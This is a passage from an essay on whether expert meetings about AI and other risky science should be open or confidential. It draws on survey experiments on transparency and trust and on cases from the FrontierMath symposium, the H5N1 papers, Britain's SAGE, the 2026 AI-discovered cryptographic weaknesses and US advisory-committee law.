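Journalists could get an answer quickly because the society had named Hamilton and his job. Under the Chatham House Rule, delegates could still have repeated the story, but without identifying him, so reporters would not have known whom to ask. The correction didn't reach everyone. On 5 June, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) fact-checked an Instagram video that still presented the attack as real. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, so the correction depends on the word of Hamilton and the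 Air Force.

### The mathematicians' meeting of 2025

Reporters covering a closed meeting depend on the participants who will talk to them. On 17 and 18 May 2025, Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, brought mathematicians to Berkeley, California, to write problems too hard for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The problems would become the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability.

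Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* described experts astonished that the model had beaten them at problem after problem. Ken Ono, a number theorist, called its reasoning "frightening". The Financial Times column *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) was calmer but reported "a general feeling of awe". Both articles quoted the same two participants, Ono and Yang-Hui He, and disclosed that Ono was a freelance consultant to Epoch. Scientific American added that Ono was also a judge at the meeting.

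In July another mathematician, Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, published a correction with input from five colleagues.

| Point | Press accounts | Asok's account |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | "Clandestine" | Invitation-only, but advertised on social media |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Participants could communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app | Covered only information about the problems |
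| Participants | Thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians | A thin cross-section of the field, mostly from California |
| The $1,500 payment | He earned it for a problem that stumped the model | Epoch paid it for taking part |
| Correct answers | The model solved some of the field's hardest solvable problems | Some came from solving a much simpler, related problem |

Asok was right about the secrecy. Epoch AI's public web page, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, had given the date, city and judges. The two descriptions of the non-disclosure agreement may both be true, because Scientific American explains that the Signal rule kept the problems out of material that AI companies might use to train their models. This is a good reason for confidentiality, and it is unrelated to hiding participants' opinions. Because the agreement covered only the problems, Asok could publish a detailed account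 of how the model had performed.

Participants could see the model's written reasoning, and sometimes it showed that a correct answer had come from a shortcut. Asok compared this to a student who gets the right answer for the wrong reason and fails the exam. Stories about the model's successes also spread between the working groups and produced what Asok called an echo effect, so a reporter who interviewed people from several groups might have heard about the same success several times.

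The story became more dramatic as other outlets reused it. Live Science reprinted Scientific American's article as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, a headline that did not reflect the ten problems the model had failed to solve. The reprint describes o4-mini as solving some of "the world's hardest solvable problems", while Scientific American's page now reads "the field's hardest".

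Scientific American reported that OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's questions, but not that Epoch had apologised in January for initially failing to disclose the company's funding. The Financial Times reported the apology and added that this failure had raised suspicions that OpenAI's models had seen some of the problems in advance. An official using the results to judge the model's ability would have wanted to know that.

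Asok gave the more careful account of what happened in Berkeley, but also urged caution about using it to predict how good AI would become at mathematical research. The models then improved very quickly. By 2026 an Understanding AI reporter was interviewing 20 mathematicians about rapid progress in their field for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. An official who had believed the more excited articles would have overestimated o4-mini but been better prepared for its successors.

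## Whether openness earns public trust

Most members of the public must judge a meeting by the little they hear about it, whereas an official who doubts a summary can sometimes ask who was in the room. In survey experiments, openness has usually raised trust slightly, and publishing the reasons for a decision has often raised it about as much as showing the whole process. People reacted more strongly when they learned that a process had been secret.

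Trust in a decision is different from trust in the people behind it. After an AI summit, someone might welcome a promise to test models and believe the scientists who recommended it, but doubt that the companies will run the tests properly. Americans make similar distinctions in health policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,650 adults in February 2026 and reported in *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) that they had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders. A meeting that makes its experts look honest may therefore not increase trust in the companies that attended.

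### Watching the process or reading the reasons

An organiser can let people follow a discussion, which researchers call process transparency, or keep it closed and explain afterwards why the group decided as it did, which they call rationale transparency.

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) gave participants invented stories about a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some participants read the reasons for the rules, while others learned how the deliberations had gone. The working paper behind the article, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), reports that people accepted the process more readily when they had some insight into the reasoning. Careful reasons given after a closed meeting were enough. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally.

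Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested the same distinction on 1,546 Dutch adults in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* Each participant read about the regulator for finance, health care or education. A control group read only a general description. Everyone else read that the regulator had given an offender a second chance and later imposed a penalty. Some also read about the procedure (such as hearings), the reasons, or both. All participants then answered nine questions about their trust in the regulator.

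Those who read about the decision trusted the regulator more, but this accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Overall, reading the reasons for the decision raised trust no more than reading about the procedure, and the education regulator was the only exception. For the finance regulator, openness made no significant difference to trust. The researchers suggest that finance may be too abstract and technical for a short text to make the regulator seem less remote. Only 28 per cent of participants said they had a good idea of what that regulator did, compared with more than half for each of the others. An institute that tests frontier AI models would probably face the same difficulty.

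Some of the gain in trust may have had little to do with openness. People who read only the decision ended up trusting the regulators about as much as people who also read an explanation. Participants generally preferred the penalty to the second chance, so they may have been pleased that the regulator had punished somebody. A panel that recommends something unpopular could not count on the same reaction.

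Giving the reasons for a decision can earn as much trust as giving a full account of the process, because sceptical readers are most likely to ask whether the decision was justified. They cannot tell that from knowing that a panel held three hearings, and few people will read a transcript anyway. But participants in these experiments could not check whether the reasons were the real ones, so a panel that invented respectable reasons might have earned just as much trust.

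Across the wider literature, openness has a small positive effect on trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 49 studies of transparency and trust in government and found an average effect of 0.13, which is small by the usual standards. The effect was weaker for openness about how governments make decisions, the kind most relevant to expert meetings.

Recent work adds some support for giving reasons. An earlier experiment found that people trust decisions made by algorithms more when they get an explanation, and that access to the algorithm matters much less. When Fang and colleagues repeated it in 2025, explanations raised trust again, but access mattered too, according to the replication database FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Participants were judging software, though, and may react differently to a panel of people.

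### When openness lowers trust

Openness can reduce public trust when it shows people something they dislike. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite experiments in which transparency made decisions seem less legitimate, especially on contested subjects. De Fine Licht ran a separate experiment with 1,032 people to test whether the effect depends on the policy area (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). Frontier AI is a contested subject, and viewers of an open panel might see one expert dismiss a danger that another considers likely.

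Visible conflict doesn't always do harm. The reporters at Asilomar still wrote mostly respectful articles, but they had heard what the arguments were about. Someone who sees a 20-second clip of a quarrel has much less context.

Released documents can mislead the public. In 2009 hackers released thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Some readers thought they had found proof of a cover-up, but several inquiries cleared the scientists of wrongdoing. Social Science Space's *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025) attributes the misreading to a lack of context. It also describes how people trusted doctors less after learning about their ties to industry, because many had assumed that doctors had none.

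The climate scientists deserved the trust they lost, but patients who learned about doctors' industry ties had good reason to be more careful. If an AI panel's published interests show that half its members own shares in AI companies, the public may be right to trust it less. High trust doesn't prove that a process is good either, since many people in Britain believed official reassurances about mad cow disease for years.

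Publishing only good news can make readers suspect bias. *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency* (Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a Turkish university during the pandemic. Good news about the university made it seem more trustworthy, but also made the information look biased, which cancelled part of the gain. Bad news had the opposite effects. An AI company that reports only the tests its model passed may face the same suspicion.

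### What people think of secret talks

Juhl and Hilpert (2021), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, tested how learning that talks were secret affects people's views of the resulting agreement. In July 2017 they asked 2,575 people in a representative German panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one. For each agreement, only the description of the negotiations varied. The table shows the estimated share of people who rated the agreement positively.

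| What participants read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| All proposals went online immediately | 56% | 76% |
| The public had no access until the talks were over | 36% | 57% |

Secrecy lowered participants' ratings by about 20 percentage points compared with openness, whichever agreement they read about. The drop was similar among people who felt they gained from globalisation and people who did not, so it did not come only from those who expected to lose. It was about twice as large among highly educated participants as among the less educated.

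Participants read only about a sentence on the negotiations, and they rated an agreement rather than the negotiators. The secret version gave no reason for the secrecy. The open version mentioned no quarrels or embarrassing concessions, though real negotiations would probably have included some. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to the idea of openness more than how they would respond to watching real negotiations.

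It may also matter who reveals the information. In a master's thesis, *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door?*, Mackeviciute (2019) gave Lithuanian participants news articles written for the study about a city council's decision to build a park proposed by a property company. Some read that the council had released the details, and others read that somebody had leaked them. A comparison group got the same details without any source. The leak lowered the perceived fairness of the procedure by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, and made the council seem less trustworthy. Voluntary release brought no gain over giving no source.

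The effect on acceptance of the park itself was weak and depended on the statistical test. Each group had only about 45 people, and a smaller American trial found no effect of the leak. The thesis is only weak evidence that leaks do extra damage.

### The Harvard genome meeting of 2016

On 10 May 2016 scientists, business people, ethicists and policymakers met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building very large genomes from chemicals. HGP-write (2016), the organisers' summary, lists more than 130 participants. The organisers told them in the invitation not to invite journalists or tweet about the day. According to Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, posted that part of the invitation on Twitter on 9 May, so the public could read about the ban on publicity before the meeting started.

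In *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (2016), published on the day of the meeting, Endy and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth wrote that the organisers had originally planned to focus on "deliverables and industry involvement" and aimed to make a complete human genome in a cell line within ten years. They argued that people should first discuss openly whether it was right to proceed, because the technology could change what all human beings have in common. They asked, for example, whether it would be acceptable to synthesise Einstein's genome. They objected to the agenda as much as to the meeting being closed. The organisers' summary lists ethical and social issues among the topics, but people outside the meeting could not hear how much time was spent on them.

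The organisers explained that a scientific paper about the project was awaiting publication, and the journal's embargo restricted what they could say beforehand. The Conversation's *What does it mean for researchers, journalists and the public* reports that they decided to go ahead with the meeting, keep most journalists out and ask participants to wait until the embargo ended. At least one journalist attended anyway. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped organise the event, later said of the decision to meet in private, "I'm not sure that was the best idea."

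An embargo is a good reason to hold back a paper's findings for a few weeks, but not to close a discussion of whether the work should happen. The organisers could have held that discussion in public after the paper came out. By the time they explained themselves, the press was already covering the secrecy. The Washington Post's *Secret Harvard meeting on synthetic human genomes incites ethics debate* said that the researchers were not talking about making synthetic people, but its headline still called the meeting secret.

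The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, called the meeting "a new low in scientific accountability" in *Behind Closed Doors*. The group had also criticised a widely reported summit on gene editing the previous December for including too narrow a range of people, so openness alone would not have satisfied it. These reactions came from academics and campaigners with strong views on genetics, so they do not show how far the wider public lost trust, if it did.

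### Britain's Covid-19 advisers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers from the start of the pandemic, but at first the government published neither its members' names nor its minutes. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in early April 2020 that secrecy kept members safe and protected them from lobbying. The BMJ's *Covid-19* reports that Anne Glover, president of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, said on 21 April that she saw no reason for the secrecy and that advisers earned trust through openness.

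Three days later the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, another political aide, had attended meetings. Downing Street denied that they had taken part in the discussions. CRASSH's *Independent SAGE and their continued quest for transparency* explains that people worried politics had influenced the scientific advice before ministers received it. Outsiders could not check this because they had no minutes to consult.

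The government then gave way in stages. On 4 May it released a list of 50 names, which INGSA's *No 10 facing fresh calls for transparency over Sage pandemic advice* describes as incomplete. That day David King, a former chief scientific adviser, held the first public meeting of a rival group called Independent SAGE. King thought the pressure was working, according to Research Professional News' *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening*. GO-Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes* (2020) announced the release of the minutes on 29 May. Vallance had told MPs earlier that month that politicians should decide when to publish advice, but he now called openness "a social imperative".

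Important gaps remained in what the UK government disclosed about SAGE. Its *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* (2020) leaves out people who refused permission to be named. Many officials at the meetings also stayed anonymous, according to Research Professional News' *Officials attending advisory committee meetings remain shrouded in secrecy*. The BMJ's *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* reported that the government did not publish members' financial interests either, although a parliamentary committee had asked for this in 2011. On a frontier AI panel, where many experts have worked for developers or taken their money, leaving out financial interests would be more serious than leaving out a few names.

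It is hard to tell from polls whether publication repaired trust. The Reuters Institute found that the share of people in Britain who trusted the government for information about the virus fell from 67 per cent in mid-April to 48 per cent in late May, just as SAGE was becoming more open. But on 22 May newspapers reported that Cummings had travelled across England during the lockdown. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), who were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England after that report. The minutes came out a week later, so any benefit from them would have been very hard to detect. Trust in scientists hardly moved, and in Ipsos's annual survey more than 80 per cent of British adults trusted them to tell the truth in both 2019 and 2020.

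The public inquiry into the pandemic nevertheless recommended, in its November 2025 report on government decisions, that governments routinely publish expert advice and the minutes of advisory groups in future emergencies, with exceptions for matters such as national security and privacy. Vallance's concern about safety also had some basis. In 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, in a London park, and other scientists who had become well known received threats.

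### Whom people trust with AI

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately shared each of these doubts.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In another Pew survey, from the spring of 2025, 89 per cent of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece. The huge, accessible summit in New Delhi cannot explain India's figure, because Pew asked the question months before the summit.

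A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that people had more confidence in universities than in governments or large technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest. But the share of Americans with high trust in scientists in general fell from 58 per cent in 2020 to 36 per cent in 2025, according to the Shorenstein Center, a Harvard centre that studies media and politics. It fell more among Republicans, from 54 to 26 per cent, than among Democrats, from 67 to 50. Party loyalty clearly affects trust in experts, and better minutes of their meetings will not change that.

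None of these surveys asked about closed meetings, guest lists or published records, so they cannot show whether a more open AI summit would raise trust. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, which draws on a 2025 survey, is slightly more relevant. It finds that people are especially sceptical of government decisions when the outcome is uncertain, the benefits are distant and interests conflict. AI risk fits all three conditions. The paper suggests that using evidence better and responding more to the public can help, but the survey did not test different ways of running an expert meeting.

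### How likely people are to find out

Juhl and Hilpert's figures partly support the idea that secrecy harms trust only if somebody exposes it. People who read nothing about the environmental negotiations liked the agreement as much as those who read that the talks were open. For the trade agreement, however, approval was 12 points lower among people who read nothing about the talks than among those who read that they were open, even though nobody had exposed any secrecy. Secrecy never won more approval than openness in these figures, and it risked losing a lot. It might still have been worth the risk if it had produced a better agreement, or if open talks would have looked worse than the experiment assumed.

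The risk of exposure rises quickly with the number of guests. If each guest independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the meeting, the chance that at least one of *n* guests does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 11 per cent for 12 guests, 26 per cent for 30 and 78 per cent for 150, roughly the number Endy and Zoloth reported at Harvard. Real guests influence one another, and the chance is much higher if one of them objects to the meeting on principle, as Endy did.

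Exposure is less certain than the known cases suggest, because nobody can count the meetings that stayed secret. The AI researchers' discussions at Lake Como in 1972 stayed out of public view for about half a century. Small, dull or inconsequential meetings can probably stay private indefinitely, but a large meeting that affects government policy on frontier AI probably cannot, because so many reporters now cover the companies. In August 2026, people whom officials had briefed on the unpublished White House framework soon described its contents to journalists.

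An organiser who needs confidentiality can avoid most of this risk by announcing the meeting in advance, naming the participants and explaining why the discussion is closed. Nobody can then expose the meeting's existence, although someone could still leak what was said. The experiments here did not test confidentiality that organisers announce and justify beforehand. If Mackeviciute's result holds more widely, the announcement will not win much trust, but it should prevent the loss of trust that follows when a newspaper reveals the meeting first.

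## What to withhold, what to record and when to release it

An organiser who explains why a meeting is closed has to know whether the aim is to protect a person, such as an engineer who admits that a safety test failed, or to protect information that could help someone cause harm. The Chatham House Rule protects the engineer but does not contain the dangerous information, because participants may repeat what they heard.

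### Protecting a speaker and protecting a secret

Suppose a researcher at a workshop describes a flaw in a safeguard that many AI companies use. If the notes explain the flaw, an attacker can exploit it even if the researcher isn't named. Leaving out how the flaw works would tell an attacker little, but the researcher may still get in trouble at work if the notes name them.

Inviting more people who might have made the same remark helps conceal who made it, but dangerous details are safest with the few people who can act on them.

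The need for secrecy also ends at different times for speakers' names and for technical details. A speaker may want anonymity until they change jobs or retire. Details of a technical weakness need protection until people have fixed it, or until so many others have found it that secrecy is pointless.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one project at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. NIH funded both.

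The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that could be misused, to review the two papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December the board advised the journals to print the conclusions without key details, though the journals were free to ignore this advice. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* explains that the board feared someone could use the data to make and release a highly dangerous virus. According to MDedge, the methods sections worried the board most.

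The advice came too late to keep the discovery secret, because Fouchier had described the result at a conference in Malta in September. Public health laboratories wanted the details so that they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for sharing the details with those laboratories alone. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

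On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva about the papers. The 22 participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, representatives of the two journals, officials from the agency that had paid for the work, the NSABB's chair and the heads of several flu laboratories. Only a few came from outside flu research. The group wanted both papers published in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. It thought incomplete papers would be little use to health agencies and selective sharing would be too hard to arrange.

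These participants understood the experiments very well, but most had a stake in flu research, and two had written the papers in question. Including more experts on terrorism or laboratory accidents might have changed the conclusion, or at least made it harder to dismiss as self-interested.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NIH (2012) attributed the change to clearer manuscripts, advice from flu experts, security information and unpublished data on the disease. Fouchier had by then made clear that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka suggested that the board now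 better understood how the work could help public health. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the government had also announced a new policy for reviewing risky research the day before the result.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in an April letter to NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers likely to produce the result they got. He thought the board had heard a one-sided case, partly from scientists with an interest in the research. The letter soon leaked. Osterholm also directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre whose news service covered the dispute.

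The new evidence may have justified the reversal even if the meeting was unbalanced. Outsiders could not tell, because the board met in private and some of its evidence was unpublished or came from security agencies. A public list of the speakers and their interests would have let people test Osterholm's complaint without revealing anything about the virus. The vote count was more helpful, since readers could see from it that a third of the voting members had objected to publishing Fouchier's paper.

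The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a potentially dangerous export and made him obtain a licence before sending the final version to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No journal printed an incomplete version, so the board's first advice delayed the details by about six months.

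### Private analysis before a public warning

Mirror life would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Nobody has made any. Some scientists fear that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, whose immune systems might fail to recognise them.

These scientists had more time than the NSABB, because no finished experiment was waiting for publication and nobody was likely to make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. They first checked the argument privately with specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields. On 12 December 2024, 38 of them published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger was much smaller than they feared. Drew Endy and George Church, who had disagreed about the closed Harvard genome meeting, both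 signed.

Open discussion followed, including conferences on mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester in September. Chemists who make mirror-image molecules for medicines could read the report and object that broad restrictions might stop harmless work.

The private stage gave the scientists a chance to drop the warning quietly if it turned out to be mistaken. But it also meant that a self-selected group had settled on a recommendation and gathered many famous supporters before critics could read the evidence. By describing the danger in public, the scientists accepted that someone malicious might read about it. Publishing was easier to justify when nobody could yet act on the information. By contrast, a company that finds a flaw in an AI model already in use may have only days to decide what to publish.

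### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In 2026, researchers testing unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter began with private conversations in the summer, which stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported their progress to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American systems.

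The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from two official texts with different emphases. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other offices that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The other text, an NSA notice, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) took its headline from this notice. But in the passage that *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces, the NSA applied the words "significant threat" to the discoveries together with existing worries about quantum computers.

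Many people also confused the discoveries with Anthropic's unrelated research, published two days earlier, on a theoretical attack against the newer methods. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to clear this up in a joint statement. They outlined what they had found but withheld anything that would help someone reproduce it.

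| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are mathematical and affect some cryptography in use | Which algorithms |
| The discovery | Each company made it separately while testing unreleased models | Methods and exact dates |
| The danger | No immediate threat to the public; US post-quantum standards unaffected | Evidence that would let outsiders check this |
| The government's role | Officials knew early and advised on "what to disclose and when" | What officials asked for |
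| The response | Both companies will move their own systems by mid-2027 | Any date for naming the algorithms |

The statement also left out a nontechnical fact. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had done so. The New York Times had already reported the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, so leaving them out of the statement did little to keep them secret.

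The companies did quote an argument against slowing down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) responded to the government's warning a day before the joint statement appeared. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure where defenders need time to prepare. But she argues that cryptographic methods become trusted by surviving attacks, and that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument does describe how cryptographers have tested their methods for decades.

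### Warning people without giving away the method

Whether a partial warning makes sense depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can move. In an invented example, attackers would find a weakness on their own in 12 months. If the discoverers published their method, attackers would need only 3 months. If they announced only that the weakness existed, attackers would know it was worth looking for and would need 9 months. Users would take 6 months to switch to something safer and would not start without a warning.

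Full publication would leave these users exposed for 3 months. Complete secrecy would leave them unprotected when the attackers succeeded in month 12. A warning without the method would let them finish switching 3 months before the attackers succeeded. An organisation that needs four years to switch would be exposed in every case, but a warning would at least let it start. Switching also does not protect messages that an adversary has already collected and stored.

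Partial disclosure is hard to maintain once many people know the secret. Tsai quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and named two widely used families of cryptography that readers should assume were affected. This may have been general caution, but because he knew the details, it also gave attackers a hint.

Governments can make a partial warning more believable by confirming it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. This gave the public some assurance without revealing the dangerous details. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation was not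 wholly independent.

In the bird flu dispute, experts from outside government voted on what to withhold, and the board published the count. In the cryptography case, companies and officials decided between themselves. According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work and a rule that would give it a first look at significant AI-assisted findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such research. An agency that breaks codes could be tempted to use a weakness against foreign targets before anyone fixes it. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, when the NSA urged people to switch.

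A pause could also help rivals catch up. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. Geo News reports that Anthropic lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese developers kept working, the pause may have erased almost two-thirds of Anthropic's lead in this research.

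### American law on advisory committees

NSABB (2012) described itself in a March 2012 press statement as an independent federal advisory committee. Such committees come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 to make outside advice to the executive branch more visible.

An agency that sets up a committee must file a charter explaining its purpose. The members' points of view must be fairly balanced, and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests. It normally announces meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the public may attend and submit written statements. Detailed minutes list who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded. The public can also ask for the drafts and papers the committee used.

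An agency can close all or part of a meeting for specific reasons, such as protecting classified information, trade secrets or personal privacy, but it must explain the decision in writing. Closing only part of a meeting suits dangerous content well, because the committee can discuss a secret in private and the rest in public. In practice, agencies close most committee meetings, largely because many panels review grant applications that contain private or commercial information.

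The act does not apply to committees made up entirely of federal employees, or to those of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. Subcommittees that report to a larger committee can usually meet in private, and so can members who are only gathering facts or drafting. An official may also consult several outsiders together without an open meeting, as long as the official wants their individual opinions rather than the group's advice.

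A federal appeals court made the act easier to avoid in 2005. Critics had alleged that energy executives effectively joined Vice President Dick Cheney's task force on energy policy, but the court ruled that the act covered such a group only if outsiders had a vote or a veto. On this reasoning, White House officials can probably show AI executives a draft and hear their objections without admitting the public. The act would not have covered the Senate's AI forums either, because it does not apply to Congress. Courts have also been reluctant to enforce the requirement for balance, so a lawsuit over an unbalanced committee may not succeed.

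### Open evidence and private deliberation

The National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science, hear evidence in public but discuss it in private. In 1997 a court ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to their committees. The academies warned that this would threaten their independence, and Congress exempted them the same year on condition that they follow a separate set of rules.

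Under those rules, the academies publish the names and short biographies of proposed committee members and invite comments. A member with a conflict of interest may serve only if the academies consider the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. Meetings at which outsiders present evidence are open to the public. The committee can meet in private to deliberate and draft, but the academies must publish a brief summary of each closed meeting that lists the members present and the topics discussed. They later publish the final report and the names of its outside reviewers, but not what each reviewer wrote.

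This arrangement makes it easier for members to change their minds, and the public can still see who they are and what evidence they heard. A member who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent, as two members did in a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, adding an appendix that disputed the majority's findings on road safety. But outsiders cannot see how a committee reached its conclusions from the evidence, or what it removed along the way.

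The system also depends on how the academies define a conflict of interest. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) examined a committee on genetically engineered crops and identified financial conflicts among 6 of its 20 members. The committee's report had disclosed none of them. The academies replied that all members had complied with the academies' policy. An AI committee could easily have the same dispute over members who receive research grants or free computing power from developers. A company could also avoid the open sessions by informally sharing its most important test results with a committee member.

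### The Athens dialogue of 2025

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has tried to keep a fuller record without naming speakers. It held the seventh Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025, with public plenary sessions in the morning and closed discussions afterwards. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* covers a session with 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies, government AI institutes and civil society groups.

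The session followed the Chatham House Rule, but the organisers had the discussion transcribed so they could check the exact words afterwards. They then removed the names, analysed the text with the help of deliberAIde software, and published the main points.

The published text preserves some disagreement. For instance, some definitions of an AI incident cover only proven harm, while others include near misses. The experts differed over whether sudden job losses from automation should count as incidents. The Future Society states that its recommendations are ideas that "gathered notable support" and do not represent a consensus.

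Readers cannot tell whether "notable support" meant 10 people or 30, or whether company staff were for or against a proposal. The organisers could have answered both questions without naming anyone by polling participants on each recommendation and reporting the results by sector, provided each sector was large enough that nobody could identify an individual. The Future Society campaigns for international limits on AI, so an outsider may wonder whether the analysis favoured ideas the organisation already supported. An independent reader could compare the transcript with the report under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short verdict.

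Transcription may also make participants more careful. An employee might trust 35 colleagues to follow the Rule but worry that the recording could leak or that a court could demand it.

### What partial disclosure protects

| Device | What it protects | What it costs | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions without methods | Dangerous details | Outsiders cannot check or use the result | Insiders drop hints, or rivals work out the rest |
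| Early warning to those who can fix a problem | Time for repairs | Everyone else stays exposed for longer | Recipients exploit the weakness or delay the fix |
| Confirmation by someone who has seen the evidence | Dangerous details | The public has to trust the confirmer | The confirmer relies on the original source |
| Closure for a stated legal reason | Classified, commercial or personal information | Less public scrutiny | Officials seek individual advice or give outsiders no vote |
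| Open evidence, private deliberation | Members' freedom to change their minds | The reasoning stays hidden | Interested parties supply evidence informally |
| Anonymised analysis of a transcript | Speakers | Readers cannot weigh speakers' interests | Organisers select the ideas they like |
| Delayed transcript | Speakers, for a time | Errors come to light late | Participants settle matters before the meeting |

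A meeting that discusses both sensitive tests and policy will probably need to combine these methods. Organisers could keep technical details in a separate annex for the few people who need them and publish the policy discussion without names. If they mark each omission and say whether it protects a person, a trade secret or the public, readers will at least know what kind of information is missing.

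### Choosing a release date

Organisers should decide when to release a record before the meeting starts, so that participants know what they are agreeing to and nobody can extend the secrecy later to avoid embarrassment. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay may be too long for AI policy, because a regulator could write and revise a rule in that time without learning that the advice behind it was wrong. Commercial secrets about a model lose value quickly as newer models replace it, but an employee who criticised a manager may need protection for much longer. An organiser could therefore release the substance of the discussion after a year and name speakers only with their consent.

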